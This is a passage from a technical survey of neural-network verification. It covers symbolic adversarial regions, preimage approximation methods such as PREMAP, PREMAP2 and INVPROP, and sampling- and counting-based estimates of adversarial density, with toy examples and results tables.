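Small values of c cut too much at once, as in the toy example, and often leave nothing worth keeping. Raising c from 0.45 to 0.75 let PARADE find 19 more regions. Raising it further to 0.85 added no regions but made them much larger. Each additional round took about a minute. The median dips slightly at 0.55, perhaps because the eleven regions found there but not at 0.45 were small. Most of the geometric experiments used 0.65 as a compromise, so with more time PARADE could have found larger regions than those in the main results.

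### Against the gradient method

Uniform shrinking is a weak baseline. Dimitrov and colleagues also compared PARADE with a stronger one, the gradient method of Liu and colleagues, adapted from safe boxes to adversarial ones. The Liu code only handled fully connected networks, so they used it to train a new 8×200 network on MNIST and ran both methods on that. Both took about 200 seconds per region. PARADE succeeded on all 84 pairs, with a median region size of 10^184, while the gradient method succeeded on 76, with a median of 10^46.

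Spread over 784 pixels, the difference of 138 orders of magnitude means that each pixel has, on average, 1.5 times as many values in PARADE's box. PARADE clearly did better, but the comparison used one small network and the PARADE team's own adaptation of the rival method. The difference may also come partly from how the two methods bound ReLUs, rather than entirely from how they shrink a box. Liu and colleagues bound each unstable ReLU with two parallel lines because they need a simple formula to differentiate, while DeepPoly picks its lower line to suit each unit.

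How size is measured could also matter. Liu and colleagues' objective keeps every side of a region wider than zero, but a side narrower than one brightness level adds nothing to the count of images. PARADE can instead hold some pixels fixed and let others vary more.

### From a count to a share

We can only count images if brightness comes in steps. The number of images in a box is then the product of the number of values each pixel can take. The natural steps are the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image file, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If we assume these steps, we can compare the region of 10^573 images with the perturbation set that contains it.

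1. The limit ε = 0.008 equals 2.04 steps. Each colour channel of a pixel can therefore go up or down by at most two levels, which leaves five possible values.
2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three channels each, or 3,072 channels. If none of them is so close to black or full brightness that the range gets clipped, the perturbation set holds 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147.
3. The region is 10^573 / 10^2147 = 10^−1574 of the perturbation set.
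4. The 3,072nd root of 10^573 is about 1.54. This is the geometric mean of the number of values per channel.

The region's share is tiny even with clipping. If every channel of the original image were at zero or full brightness, three values per channel would remain, and the share would be 10^−893.

The same calculation, again without clipping, gives the following results for all five networks. For MNIST, where most pixels are black, clipping roughly halves the number of values allowed.

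| Network | Values allowed per channel | Values in the uniformly shrunk box | Values in PARADE's box | PARADE's share of the perturbation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 23 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 10^−947 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 61 | 2.71 | 4.27 | 10^−906 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 25 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 10^−959 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 3 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 10^−980 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 5 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 10^−1574 |

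Values per channel are much easier to compare than the raw counts. PARADE's boxes on CIFAR-10 ConvBig hold 10^193 times as many images as the uniformly shrunk ones, but the gain per channel is only 16%. The count for 8×200 is far smaller than the count for CIFAR-10 ConvSmall (10^121 against 10^486), mostly because 8×200 has 784 channels and ConvSmall has 3,072. The number of values per channel is almost the same for both.

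The mean does not show how the variation is distributed across channels. A box of 10^573 images could have about 1,900 channels that can each take two values, with the rest fixed, or 820 channels that can each take all five values, with the other 2,252 fixed. Either box would have zero size if measured as a continuous volume.

Frozen and very narrow sides also cause a rounding problem. Suppose PARADE freezes a channel at the upper end of its range, 0.008 above the original value. That is 2.04 levels, which an 8-bit file can't store. Rounding to two levels moves the image out of the box, and the proof no longer applies to it. The rounded image will often still fool the network, but someone would have to check. So the counts may overstate how many storable images have a proof, and are best taken as a measure of the regions' size in steps of 1/255.

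### Why the shares are so small

A box's share of the perturbation set is the product of its shares along each dimension. A box that covers 90% of every side covers 81% of the set in two dimensions, 10^−36 of it in 784 dimensions, and 10^−141 in 3,072 dimensions. To cover 1% of the set in 3,072 dimensions, a box would need 99.85% of every side, on average. With this many dimensions, any box that leaves out a moderate part of most sides has a negligible share, so the figure of 10^−1574 isn't in itself a sign that PARADE did badly.

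The counts are huge because images have so many channels. With 3,072 channels, allowing just two values for each already gives 10^925 images, even though the eye can't distinguish two neighbouring brightness levels. The CIFAR-10 ConvBig region contains 10^573 images, but any two of them differ by at most four levels out of 256 in any channel, so they would all look like the same photograph to a person.

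Still, PARADE proves in minutes that a whole family of images is adversarial, which individual attacks can't do. A computer that tested a trillion images per second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^30 of them. The region is also connected, while the 5,000 attacks at the start of the search could lie in separate patches with correctly classified images in between.

We can't work out from the count how much of the adversarial set the region covers, because nobody knows the size of that set. The count also doesn't measure the chance of meeting an adversarial input by accident, which depends on the adversarial density, the share of the perturbation set that is adversarial. In one demonstration in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024) added random noise 2,000 times to each of two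 pictures. The classifier got the plane wrong 4 times (0.2%) and the cat, with stronger noise, 83 times (4.15%).

Their classifier and noise levels differ from those in the PARADE experiments, but we can use their lower figure, 0.2%, as an illustration. If 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 perturbation set were adversarial, the adversarial set would hold more than 10^2144 images, and the region of 10^573 images would cover less than 10^−1571 of it. But the adversarial set could also be barely larger than the region, in which case the region would cover nearly all of it and random noise would almost never produce an adversarial image. PARADE could return the same box, with the same count, in both cases.

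## Can several regions together cover the adversarial set?

PARADE looks for one large region, but even the best single convex region can miss much of the adversarial set. In the toy network, the largest box covers only two thirds of the set. Preimage approximation instead returns a list of polytopes that don't overlap, and tracks how much of the set they cover together. For control networks with two to eight inputs, such lists often reach at least 75% coverage within minutes. On images, researchers have mostly used the technique to cover the inputs a network gets right, which is easier than covering the adversarial ones.

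### Keep what the bound proves, then split

Preimage approximation starts from the same linear lower bound L on the margin as PARADE. PARADE shrinks the box until L is positive everywhere in it, whereas preimage approximation keeps the box fixed and selects the part where L is already positive. This part is a polytope, because it is the box cut by one linear inequality per rival class. Every point in it is adversarial, because the margin is at least L and L is positive there.

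On the whole unit square, the inputs of both toy neurons range from −1 to 1. With the lines h1 ≥ z1 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2,

g ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3x2 − 3)/2.

So every input with x1 + 3x2 > 3 is adversarial. These inputs form a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 2/3) and (1, 1). Its area is 1/6, which is 44% of the adversarial set's area of 3/8.

To cover more, we split the square along the line x1 = x2, where the second neuron switches between on and off. The bound becomes 2x2 − 1 on one side and x1 + x2 − 1 on the other. It is positive on the two triangles of the exact description, so one split raises the coverage to 100%. The first neuron is still relaxed in both halves, but the lower bound h1 ≥ z1 is inexact only where that neuron is off, and no adversarial inputs lie there.

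On larger networks, the method repeats these steps:

1. Compute L on each new region and keep the polytope where it is positive.
2. Estimate how much of the wanted set each region still leaves uncovered, and pick the region that leaves the most.
3. Split that region in two, either at the middle of an input coordinate or where a neuron switches.
4. Stop when the list reaches the target coverage or the time runs out.

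The list of regions is valid whenever the splitting stops. PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, follows this scheme. They also prove that a split never reduces the covered volume, as long as the method doesn't retune its relaxation between splits.

PREMAP tunes the relaxation for a different goal than a verifier does. A verifier picks the slope α in h1 ≥ αz1 to make the lowest value of L as high as possible. PREMAP picks it to make the polytope as large as possible. In the toy, these goals conflict:

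| α | Lowest value of L on the square | Area where L is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.167 |

The slope with the poorest worst case proves the most inputs adversarial, while the slopes with the best worst case prove none. PREMAP estimates the volume by drawing random points and counting those with L above zero. This count changes in jumps as α varies, so to tune α, PREMAP instead scores each point with the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gradient steps can increase.

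### One wrong class at a time

PREMAP requires the chosen outputs to be defined by a list of linear inequalities, so they must form a convex set. The outputs where class t has the highest score meet this requirement, but the outputs where any wrong class has the highest score generally don't. For example, suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The scores (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2) both give a wrong class, but their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), gives the correct one, so the set of wrong outputs isn't convex. Covering all the wrong classes therefore takes one run for each, or nine runs for ten classes. Each input has only one top class, so regions from different runs don't overlap and their volumes can be added.

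The outputs for the correct class form a convex set, and approximating its preimage helps locate the adversarial inputs. An under-approximation contains only safe inputs, so all the adversarial inputs lie outside it, along with any safe inputs that the method failed to prove safe. An over-approximation contains every input the network gets right, so everything outside it is adversarial. This yields adversarial regions for all wrong classes in one run. The outside of a polytope isn't convex, but one can divide it into convex pieces, in each of which a particular rival class outscores the correct one. A third class may score higher than both, so the proof doesn't establish which wrong answer the network gives.

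### Closing in from outside

Approximating preimages from both sides predates PREMAP. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) worked backwards through the layers with interpolants to extract simple control laws and compact descriptions of the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. Given two conditions that can't both hold, an interpolant is a third condition, ideally a simpler one, that follows from the first and contradicts the second. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, point out that the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

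*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which produces only over-approximations of the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to the chosen outputs. For a chosen direction c, it computes a lower bound on c·x over this set. Each bound defines a half-space that contains the whole preimage, and the intersection of several half-spaces encloses it more tightly.

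An ordinary verifier computes the range of each neuron from the limits on the input alone. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, which it enforces with a multiplier, just as β-CROWN enforces a split. Suppose we want all inputs that the toy network gets wrong by a margin of at least 0.1. Since h2 is never negative, h1 must be at least 0.1. On the unit square, h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2, so z1 must be at least −0.8. With this new lower limit, the upper bound on h1 tightens to (z1 + 0.8)/1.8, and z1 must be at least −0.62. Repeating this step raises the limit above zero in the seventh round. The first neuron is then always on and needs no relaxation. Two half-spaces, x2 ≥ 0.55 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.1, describe the set exactly, without any splits.

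These repeated rounds made a large difference on a control task with two inputs that involved finding the states from which a system reaches an obstacle in ten steps. INVPROP took 18 seconds to produce an enclosure with 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The previous best method took 43 seconds, and its enclosure was about 4,000 times too large.

Kotha and colleagues also added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN for ordinary robustness queries. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, this raised the number of hard queries proved from 48 to 54 out of 116. They applied the output condition only to the last two intermediate layers, because the computation needed to refine all layers grows with the square of the network's depth. They expect the method to work best with boxes when the network has many inputs, since a box needs only two half-spaces per coordinate.

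*Out of the Shadows* (2025) also maps the unsafe outputs back to the input space and encloses all the inputs that could cause them. The method repeatedly removes parts of the input set that are provably safe, and if nothing remains, the network is safe. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the verifier CORA used this refinement in the competition.

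An enclosure like this may contain safe inputs, but it could be a useful place to start looking for a symbolic adversarial example. Unlike PARADE's starting box, a box from INVPROP is guaranteed to contain the whole adversarial set.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

With input splits, the toy network's coverage rises more slowly. Cutting the square at x2 = 1/2 gives 67%, and then cutting the upper half at x1 = 1/2 gives 89%. Further cuts bring coverage closer to 100% but never reach it, because the second neuron switches along a diagonal, which boxes can't match exactly.

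But on real control tasks, input splits often need far fewer regions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on small parts of the input space, with a coverage target of 75%. The Cartpole controller balances a pole on a cart, Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back to its leader.

| Task | Inputs | Polytopes (input splits) | Time | Polytopes (neuron splits) | Time |
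|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 | 4.2 s | 106 | 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 | 35.1 s | 134 | 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 | 3.6 s | 226 | 34.9 s |

Splitting on an input can fix the state of many neurons at once, while splitting on a neuron is only certain to fix one. To find the best input to split, PREMAP tries a split along every coordinate and compares the volumes of the resulting polytopes. This is practical with eight inputs, but with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it takes hundreds of trial splits per step and can exceed the memory of a graphics processor. PREMAP therefore splits on neurons for images.

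Which region to split, and where, can matter more than how tight the bounds are. On a Dubinsrejoin task, Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with a newer version of INVPROP that can also under-approximate. INVPROP covered 44% with 295 polytopes in six minutes, while PREMAP covered 77% with 20 polytopes in 13 seconds.

The MNIST experiment used a network with six layers of 100 neurons and covered the altered images that the network still classifies correctly. The target was again 75%, and every pixel could change by up to ε.

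| ε | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

The multipliers that enforce the splits were essential at ε = 0.09. Without them, 733 polytopes covered only 17%.

Neuron splits also make a region harder to describe. A neuron in the first layer switches along a flat boundary, but the boundary of a deeper neuron is bent, so "this neuron is on" isn't a linear condition on the network's input. Instead, the polytope for the "on" side can require a linear lower bound on the neuron's input to be positive, and the polytope for the "off" side can require a linear upper bound to be negative. The two polytopes leave out any inputs that meet neither condition.

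Zhang and colleagues write that any linear function between the two bounds can serve as the boundary for both sides. This keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but an input on the "off" side of such a boundary may have the neuron on, and the bound computed for the "off" half may not hold there. PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP, avoids this problem by defining each region by the neurons' actual states, so a region may no longer be a pure polytope.

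### What PREMAP2 changes

PREMAP splits on the neuron that divides its random samples most evenly. In the toy example, both neurons divide the square in half, so this rule gives no basis for choosing between them. But splitting on the second neuron raises coverage from 44% to 100%, while splitting on the first doesn't change it.

Björklund and colleagues tried ten ways of scoring neurons for PREMAP2 and chose a weighted sum of four. All four measure how far a neuron's relaxation is from its true output, and three also account for the neuron's influence on the final bound. Scores of this kind are rules of thumb, but in their tests they were associated with faster progress, while PREMAP's rule was associated with slower progress. In the toy example, they would favour the first neuron, because its lower line falls to −1 where its true output is 0.

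PREMAP2 would lose little by this choice, because it skips any region where none of its samples fall in the target set. The half where the first neuron is off has no adversarial inputs, so only the other half needs a second split. If a skipped region contained a few adversarial inputs, the list would miss them but would still make no false claims.

PREMAP2 also uses splits to narrow the limits on earlier layers. Suppose a region has x1 ≤ 0.4 and a split adds the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Then x2 must be at least 0.6. Narrower limits tighten the relaxation of the other neurons and shrink the space PREMAP2 samples from.

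Samples run out quickly as regions get smaller. After twenty even splits, only about one in a million of the original points is left in a given region. PREMAP draws all its points at the start, but PREMAP2 draws more whenever a region has too few. It first draws them from the input space and discards those outside the region. When it would have to discard too many, it switches to hit-and-run sampling:

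1. Start at a point inside the polytope that linear bounds place around the region.
2. Choose a random direction and find where the line in that direction leaves the polytope on both sides.
3. Jump to a random point on the line between these two ends, and repeat.

Successive points are close together, so PREMAP2 takes several jumps between the points it keeps. The polytope is slightly larger than the region, so PREMAP2 then runs the network on the kept points and rejects any whose neurons are in the wrong state.

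Björklund and colleagues switched off the improvements one at a time to see which mattered. The new scores helped the most, and skipping regions also helped a lot. The tighter limits on earlier layers had only a minor effect, since computing them also takes time.

They compared the two versions on control tasks with neuron splits and a limit of ten minutes:

| Task | Target | PREMAP coverage | Regions | Time | PREMAP2 coverage | Regions | Time |
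|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 92% | 11 | 0.9 s | 100% | 4 | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90% | 91% | 31 | 3.9 s | 96% | 7 | 0.8 s |
| Lunarlander | 75% | 49% | 4,930 | 600 s | 75% | 172 | 30 s |
| Cartpole | 75% | 27% | 4,662 | 600 s | 78% | 16 | 21 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75% | 0% | 3,725 | 600 s | 47% | 1,421 | 596 s |

The comparison somewhat favors PREMAP2, because PREMAP does much better on these tasks with input splits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PREMAP with input splits reached 75% on Dubinsrejoin in 183 seconds, though on different hardware. PREMAP2 with neuron splits didn't reach 75% in ten minutes.

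### Patches on traffic signs

In the patch experiments, an attacker can give any colours to a small rectangle in a traffic-sign photograph but can't change the rest. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels at random positions. With three colour channels, this leaves 27 to 108 free inputs. They tested a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional one whose first layer alone has 28,800 neurons. A run counted as complete if it reached 90% coverage within ten minutes. "Hard" cases are those where at least one method needed a split. ProbSpec is a rival method that splits only on inputs.

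| Network | Method | Completed (all) | Completed (hard) | Average coverage (all) | Average coverage (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 54% | 37% |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 88% | 84% |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 31% | 5% |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 30% | 37% | 31% |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 13% | 5% | 12% | 5% |

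Input splits worked well with eight inputs but are nearly useless here. On the convolutional network, PREMAP2 tends to either finish or cover little. The 70% of runs that finished each have at least 90% coverage, so the others can average at most about 27%. Patches near the centre of the picture are harder than patches near the edge, presumably because the sign is in the centre.

In these runs, PREMAP2 covered patches that keep the predicted class, so we can learn little from the results about how well it would cover the adversarial patches. Suppose 1% of all patches are adversarial and PREMAP2 covers 90% of the harmless ones. It has then proved 89.1% of all patches harmless and left 10.9% undecided, and the adversarial patches make up less than a tenth of that remainder. To cover them directly, one would have to run PREMAP2 for each of the other 42 kinds of sign in the dataset, and each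 target set could be a tiny share of the possible patches.

### The regions are proved, the coverage is estimated

In all these results, the proof applies to the individual regions. Coverage is a ratio of two volumes, and PREMAP and PREMAP2 estimate both by sampling. On the toy network's grid, 15 of the 35 adversarial points satisfy x1 + 3x2 > 3, so the estimated coverage is 43%, compared with a true value of 44%. A different sample could change this estimate, but every point in the triangle would still be adversarial.

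The difference matters most when the estimate is 100%. For one MNIST image with ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN couldn't determine within its time limit whether the network was robust. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that, according to Zhang and colleagues, covered 100% of the perturbation set "up to sampling error". If the polytopes covered the whole set, the network would be robust there. But sampling can't rule out a small gap between them that contains an adversarial example.

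PREMAP2 uses bootstrapping to add confidence intervals to its volume estimates. It redraws its samples at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and measures how much the volumes vary. The volume of a region after several splits is a product of estimated shares, so PREMAP2 uses the same redraws on both sides of each split to keep the shares consistent. With 2,000 samples per region, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

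A narrow interval can be misleading if the adversarial set is very small. When none of the samples is adversarial, no redraw contains an adversarial input either, so the interval for the adversarial volume runs from zero to zero. With 2,000 random samples, this would happen about 14% of the time even if the adversarial density were 0.1%. Coverage can't be estimated in that case, because both volumes in the ratio come out as zero.

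With few inputs, one can prove a minimum coverage instead of estimating the coverage. The polytopes don't overlap, so one can compute each volume exactly and add them up. Dividing the total by the volume of an over-approximation gives the minimum. In the toy example, the first upper bound on the margin is (3x2 − x1)/2. It is positive on 5/6 of the square, and this region contains the adversarial set. The first under-approximation has area 1/6, so it covers at least a fifth of the adversarial set.

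*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) instead gives guarantees that hold only with a chosen probability.

The software that divides the input space must also be correct. If it dropped a piece, the list of regions could miss adversarial inputs, and if pieces overlapped, the total would count some volume twice. VERAPAK is a verifier that divides a box of inputs into safe and unsafe boxes. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used the verification language Dafny to prove that VERAPAK's subdivision is correct and always ends. The proof uses exact real numbers, but the Python code rounds, so they also tested the code. VERAPAK can label a box unsafe if it contains a single adversarial point, so its unsafe boxes aren't necessarily symbolic adversarial examples.

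### Building a model whose preimages are known

All these methods start from a network that someone has already trained. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, instead design a model, TRIO, whose preimages are easy to write down. It has several centres, and its output is

F(x) = min over r of [ βr + φr(dr(x)) ],

where dr(x) is a stretched distance from x to centre r, βr is a constant and φr is a function that always increases with distance, possibly a neural network itself. The output is at most some level s exactly when at least one of the terms is. Because φr only increases, this means that x lies within a certain distance of that centre. The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids, at most one per centre.

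Suppose there is a single input x, with centres at 0 and 3, constants 0 and 1, and φ(d) = d² for both. The output is at most 2 if x is within √2 of the first centre or within 1 of the second. The preimage is exactly the union of the intervals [−√2, √2] and [2, 4].

Hess and Feuerriegel prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set arbitrarily closely, but their theorem doesn't limit the number of centres needed. To apply TRIO to an existing image classifier, we would have to train a TRIO model to imitate the classifier's margin. The ellipsoids would describe the TRIO model's mistakes exactly, but we could use them to prove something about the original classifier only if we could also prove a limit on how much the two models' outputs can differ.

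## Can sampling replace proof?

Sampling can show that almost all of a region is adversarial, but not that all of it is. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks that are far too large for a verifier. Researchers use it to estimate the adversarial density, the share of the perturbation set that is adversarial, without locating the adversarial inputs. They also use it to find regions that are adversarial except perhaps for a small part of their volume.

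### Estimating the adversarial density

The simplest estimate is the fraction of random inputs from the perturbation set that the network gets wrong. On the toy network, 10,000 random points give about 3,750 wrong answers, and about 95% of the time the estimate is within one percentage point of the true 37.5%. This error doesn't depend on the size of the network or its number of input variables.

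Sampling is unreliable when failures are rare. If one input in a billion is adversarial, 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the estimated density will be zero. Estimating that density to within a factor of two takes billions of samples.

### Counting with logical formulas

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that counts adversarial inputs to binarised networks in three steps, even when those inputs are rare.

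1. A binarised unit switches on when enough of its inputs have the right sign, for example when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are true. NPAQ writes down one such condition per unit. It adds the conditions that at most k pixels differ from the original and that the network's answer is wrong.
2. It translates the conditions into a standard logical form. The translation introduces auxiliary variables, and several settings of these can belong to the same image, so counting all solutions would give too high a number. NPAQ therefore counts only the distinct settings of the pixels.
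3. An approximate counter adds random conditions that each keep about half of the solutions, until a solver can list the rest. If ten such conditions leave 37 solutions, the estimate is 37 × 2^10 = 37,888.

With the default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The factor is the same whether adversarial inputs are common or extremely rare, which is the advantage over plain sampling.

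Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. For the robustness tests, they shrank MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. On a network with 100 hidden units, 11.1% of the images with at most two flipped pixels were adversarial, as were 22.3% of those with exactly five. The most accurate of the four networks had the highest adversarial share with five flipped pixels, 38.7%, though NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of the 30 images.

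These counts didn't require NPAQ. Only 5,051 images differ from a given one in at most two of 100 pixels, so one could test them all, and a density above 10% is easy to estimate by sampling. NPAQ is more useful for the larger spaces in the other experiments, such as the 2^66 possible records in a test of whether a network treats men and women differently.

The tolerance also matters when comparing networks. In 11 of 16 comparisons, networks with adversarial training had higher counts of adversarial inputs than the same networks without it. One of these differences, 615 against 561, is well within a factor of 1.8, so it could be approximation error. Tightening the factor to 1.1 took about 16 times as long and changed the counts by less than 10% on three test problems, so the real errors are probably smaller than the guarantee allows.

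### Testing whether the density is below a limit

Knowing whether the density is below some limit is often enough, and checking this can take far fewer samples than estimating the density. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, which does this check using only queries to the network. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if the density is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the density is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

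PROVERO's basic test distinguishes a density of at most θ1 from one above θ2. It takes

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. With δ = 0.01, distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 640 samples, while distinguishing 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of the limit and halves them only if the answer is still unclear. Each test gets a small part of the error probability, so the whole sequence goes wrong with probability at most δ.

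If the limit is 10%, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the true density is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to answer "no" with 99% confidence. Baluta and colleagues' baseline, which fixes the number of samples in advance, needs 55 million. The comparison overstates the saving because the baseline uses a loose formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee with 9.2 million samples.

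Five of the 38 networks in these experiments sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes and have between 15 and 50 million hidden units, compared with 62,464 in the largest network in the PARADE experiments. PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and fewer than 2% of the cases were inconclusive. ERAN, the software that contains DeepPoly, timed out on all five networks.

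A "yes" from PROVERO is much weaker than a proof of robustness. With a limit of 0.1% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it means with 99% confidence that at most 0.2% of the perturbation set is adversarial. PARADE's typical region on its largest network takes up about 10^−1574 of the perturbation set, so any "yes" from PROVERO is compatible with an adversarial region of that size. Gradient attacks find such regions easily because they follow the gradient instead of sampling at random.

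The density still gives some indication of how hard a network is to attack. For each image, Baluta and colleagues compared the largest perturbation limit at which the density stays below 0.1% with the smallest limit at which PGD succeeds. Over 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.86. So images with few adversarial inputs nearby tend to be harder to attack with PGD, even though uniform sampling can't locate the nearest adversarial example.

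### CountingProVe

For networks with ordinary weights, Marzari and colleagues give an exact counting method and an approximate one. The exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains an adversarial input and whether it contains a non-adversarial one. If it contains only adversarial inputs, the whole box is a symbolic adversarial example. If it contains both kinds, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks. It then adds up the sizes of the adversarial boxes. This took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

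CountingProVe, the approximate method, follows one random branch of these cuts at a time:

1. Sample some adversarial inputs in the current box and cut the box at their median along one coordinate.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin toss, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the exact method can finish the remaining box in a fraction of a second.
4. If this took s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s.

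On the toy network's ten-by-ten grid, 35 points are adversarial. A cut at x1 = 0.6 puts 15 of them on the left and 20 on the right. Keeping one side at random and doubling its count gives an estimate of 30 or 40, which averages exactly 35. The average is the same for any cut, because each adversarial point has a one in two chance of being kept.

A single estimate may be much too high, so CountingProVe divides it by 2^β for some small β. The average estimate is then the true count divided by 2^β, so by Markov's inequality, an estimate exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^−β. CountingProVe runs t times and keeps the smallest estimate, which is too high only if all t are. This has probability at most 2^−βt, which is 2^−7, or 0.8%, for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Running the method on the inputs that aren't adversarial gives an upper limit in the same way. Marzari and colleagues give the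 resulting interval a confidence of at least 99%, but either end could be wrong, and adding the two error probabilities lowers the guaranteed confidence to 98.4%.

On one two-input network, the computation took 42 minutes instead of nearly four hours and gave an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%, which contains the true density of 20.8%. On a network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance family, four hours of computation gave an interval of 2.35% to 5.22% for the share of inputs that break a safety rule.

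Plain sampling does better than this. In later experiments with the same ACAS Xu network and rule, sampling a million random inputs took half a second and put the violation rate at 2.65%, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. CountingProVe could have an advantage only if violations were much rarer, but then its first step would rarely find the violations it needs to balance the cuts. Many branches would end in a box with no violations, and a single such branch makes the lower limit zero.

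### How many samples does a box need?

To find by sampling where the failures are, which a density doesn't show, one proposes a box, draws random points inside it and accepts the box if all the points fool the network. The purity of a box is the share of its volume that is adversarial.

Suppose the purity is below some required level R. Each random point then fools the network with a probability below R, so all n points do with a probability below R^n. To make this at most δ, one needs R^n ≤ δ, which means

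n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln R reverses the inequality. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, ln δ / ln R = 4.605 / 0.005013 = 918.7, so 919 samples are enough.

| Required purity | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 459 | 688 |
| 99.5% | 919 | 1,379 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 99.9999% | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, but cutting the permitted impurity by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. No number of samples can establish a purity of 100%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so 919 samples are enough whether a box has two inputs or 150,000.

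The confidence applies to the test, not to an individual box. A box that isn't pure enough has at most a 1% chance of passing, but a search that tries 10,000 such boxes may still accept about 100 of them. The samples must also be new. If someone draws a box around points already known to be adversarial, those points are not evidence about the rest of the box.

### Searching for nearly pure boxes

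*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) turns this test into a search called ε-ProVe. It samples points in a box and computes the margin at each. If all margins have the same sign, it labels the box safe or unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, preferably where this best separates the safe points from the unsafe ones, and stops when the pieces reach a minimum size. It needs about 3,200 samples per box to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, a purity of 99.5% in up to 10,000 boxes at once. The experiments used 3,500.

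In the experiments, ε-ProVe searched for safe boxes, but the same procedure can find unsafe ones. It usually finished in under 30 seconds on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. For one of these networks, it returned 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the input range, while sampling estimated that 99.25% of the range was safe. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it took a minute.

On a small network, Marzari and colleagues also checked the result with an exact counter. Of 252 boxes, 250 contained no violations, and the other two contained 0.03% and 0.05%. The guarantee allowed up to 0.5%.

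The weakness of ε-ProVe is that it returns so many boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* presents RF-ProVe, which uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each see a different selection of the data, to find fewer and larger ones. The steps are:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and record the network's answer for each.
2. Train many decision trees to predict these answers. Each tree makes at most five cuts on the way to a leaf, so every leaf is a box.
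3. Take the leaves that contain only inputs with the wanted answer. Draw n new points in each, and discard the leaf if any point has a different answer.
4. Collect the remaining boxes, which may overlap, until they reach the target coverage.

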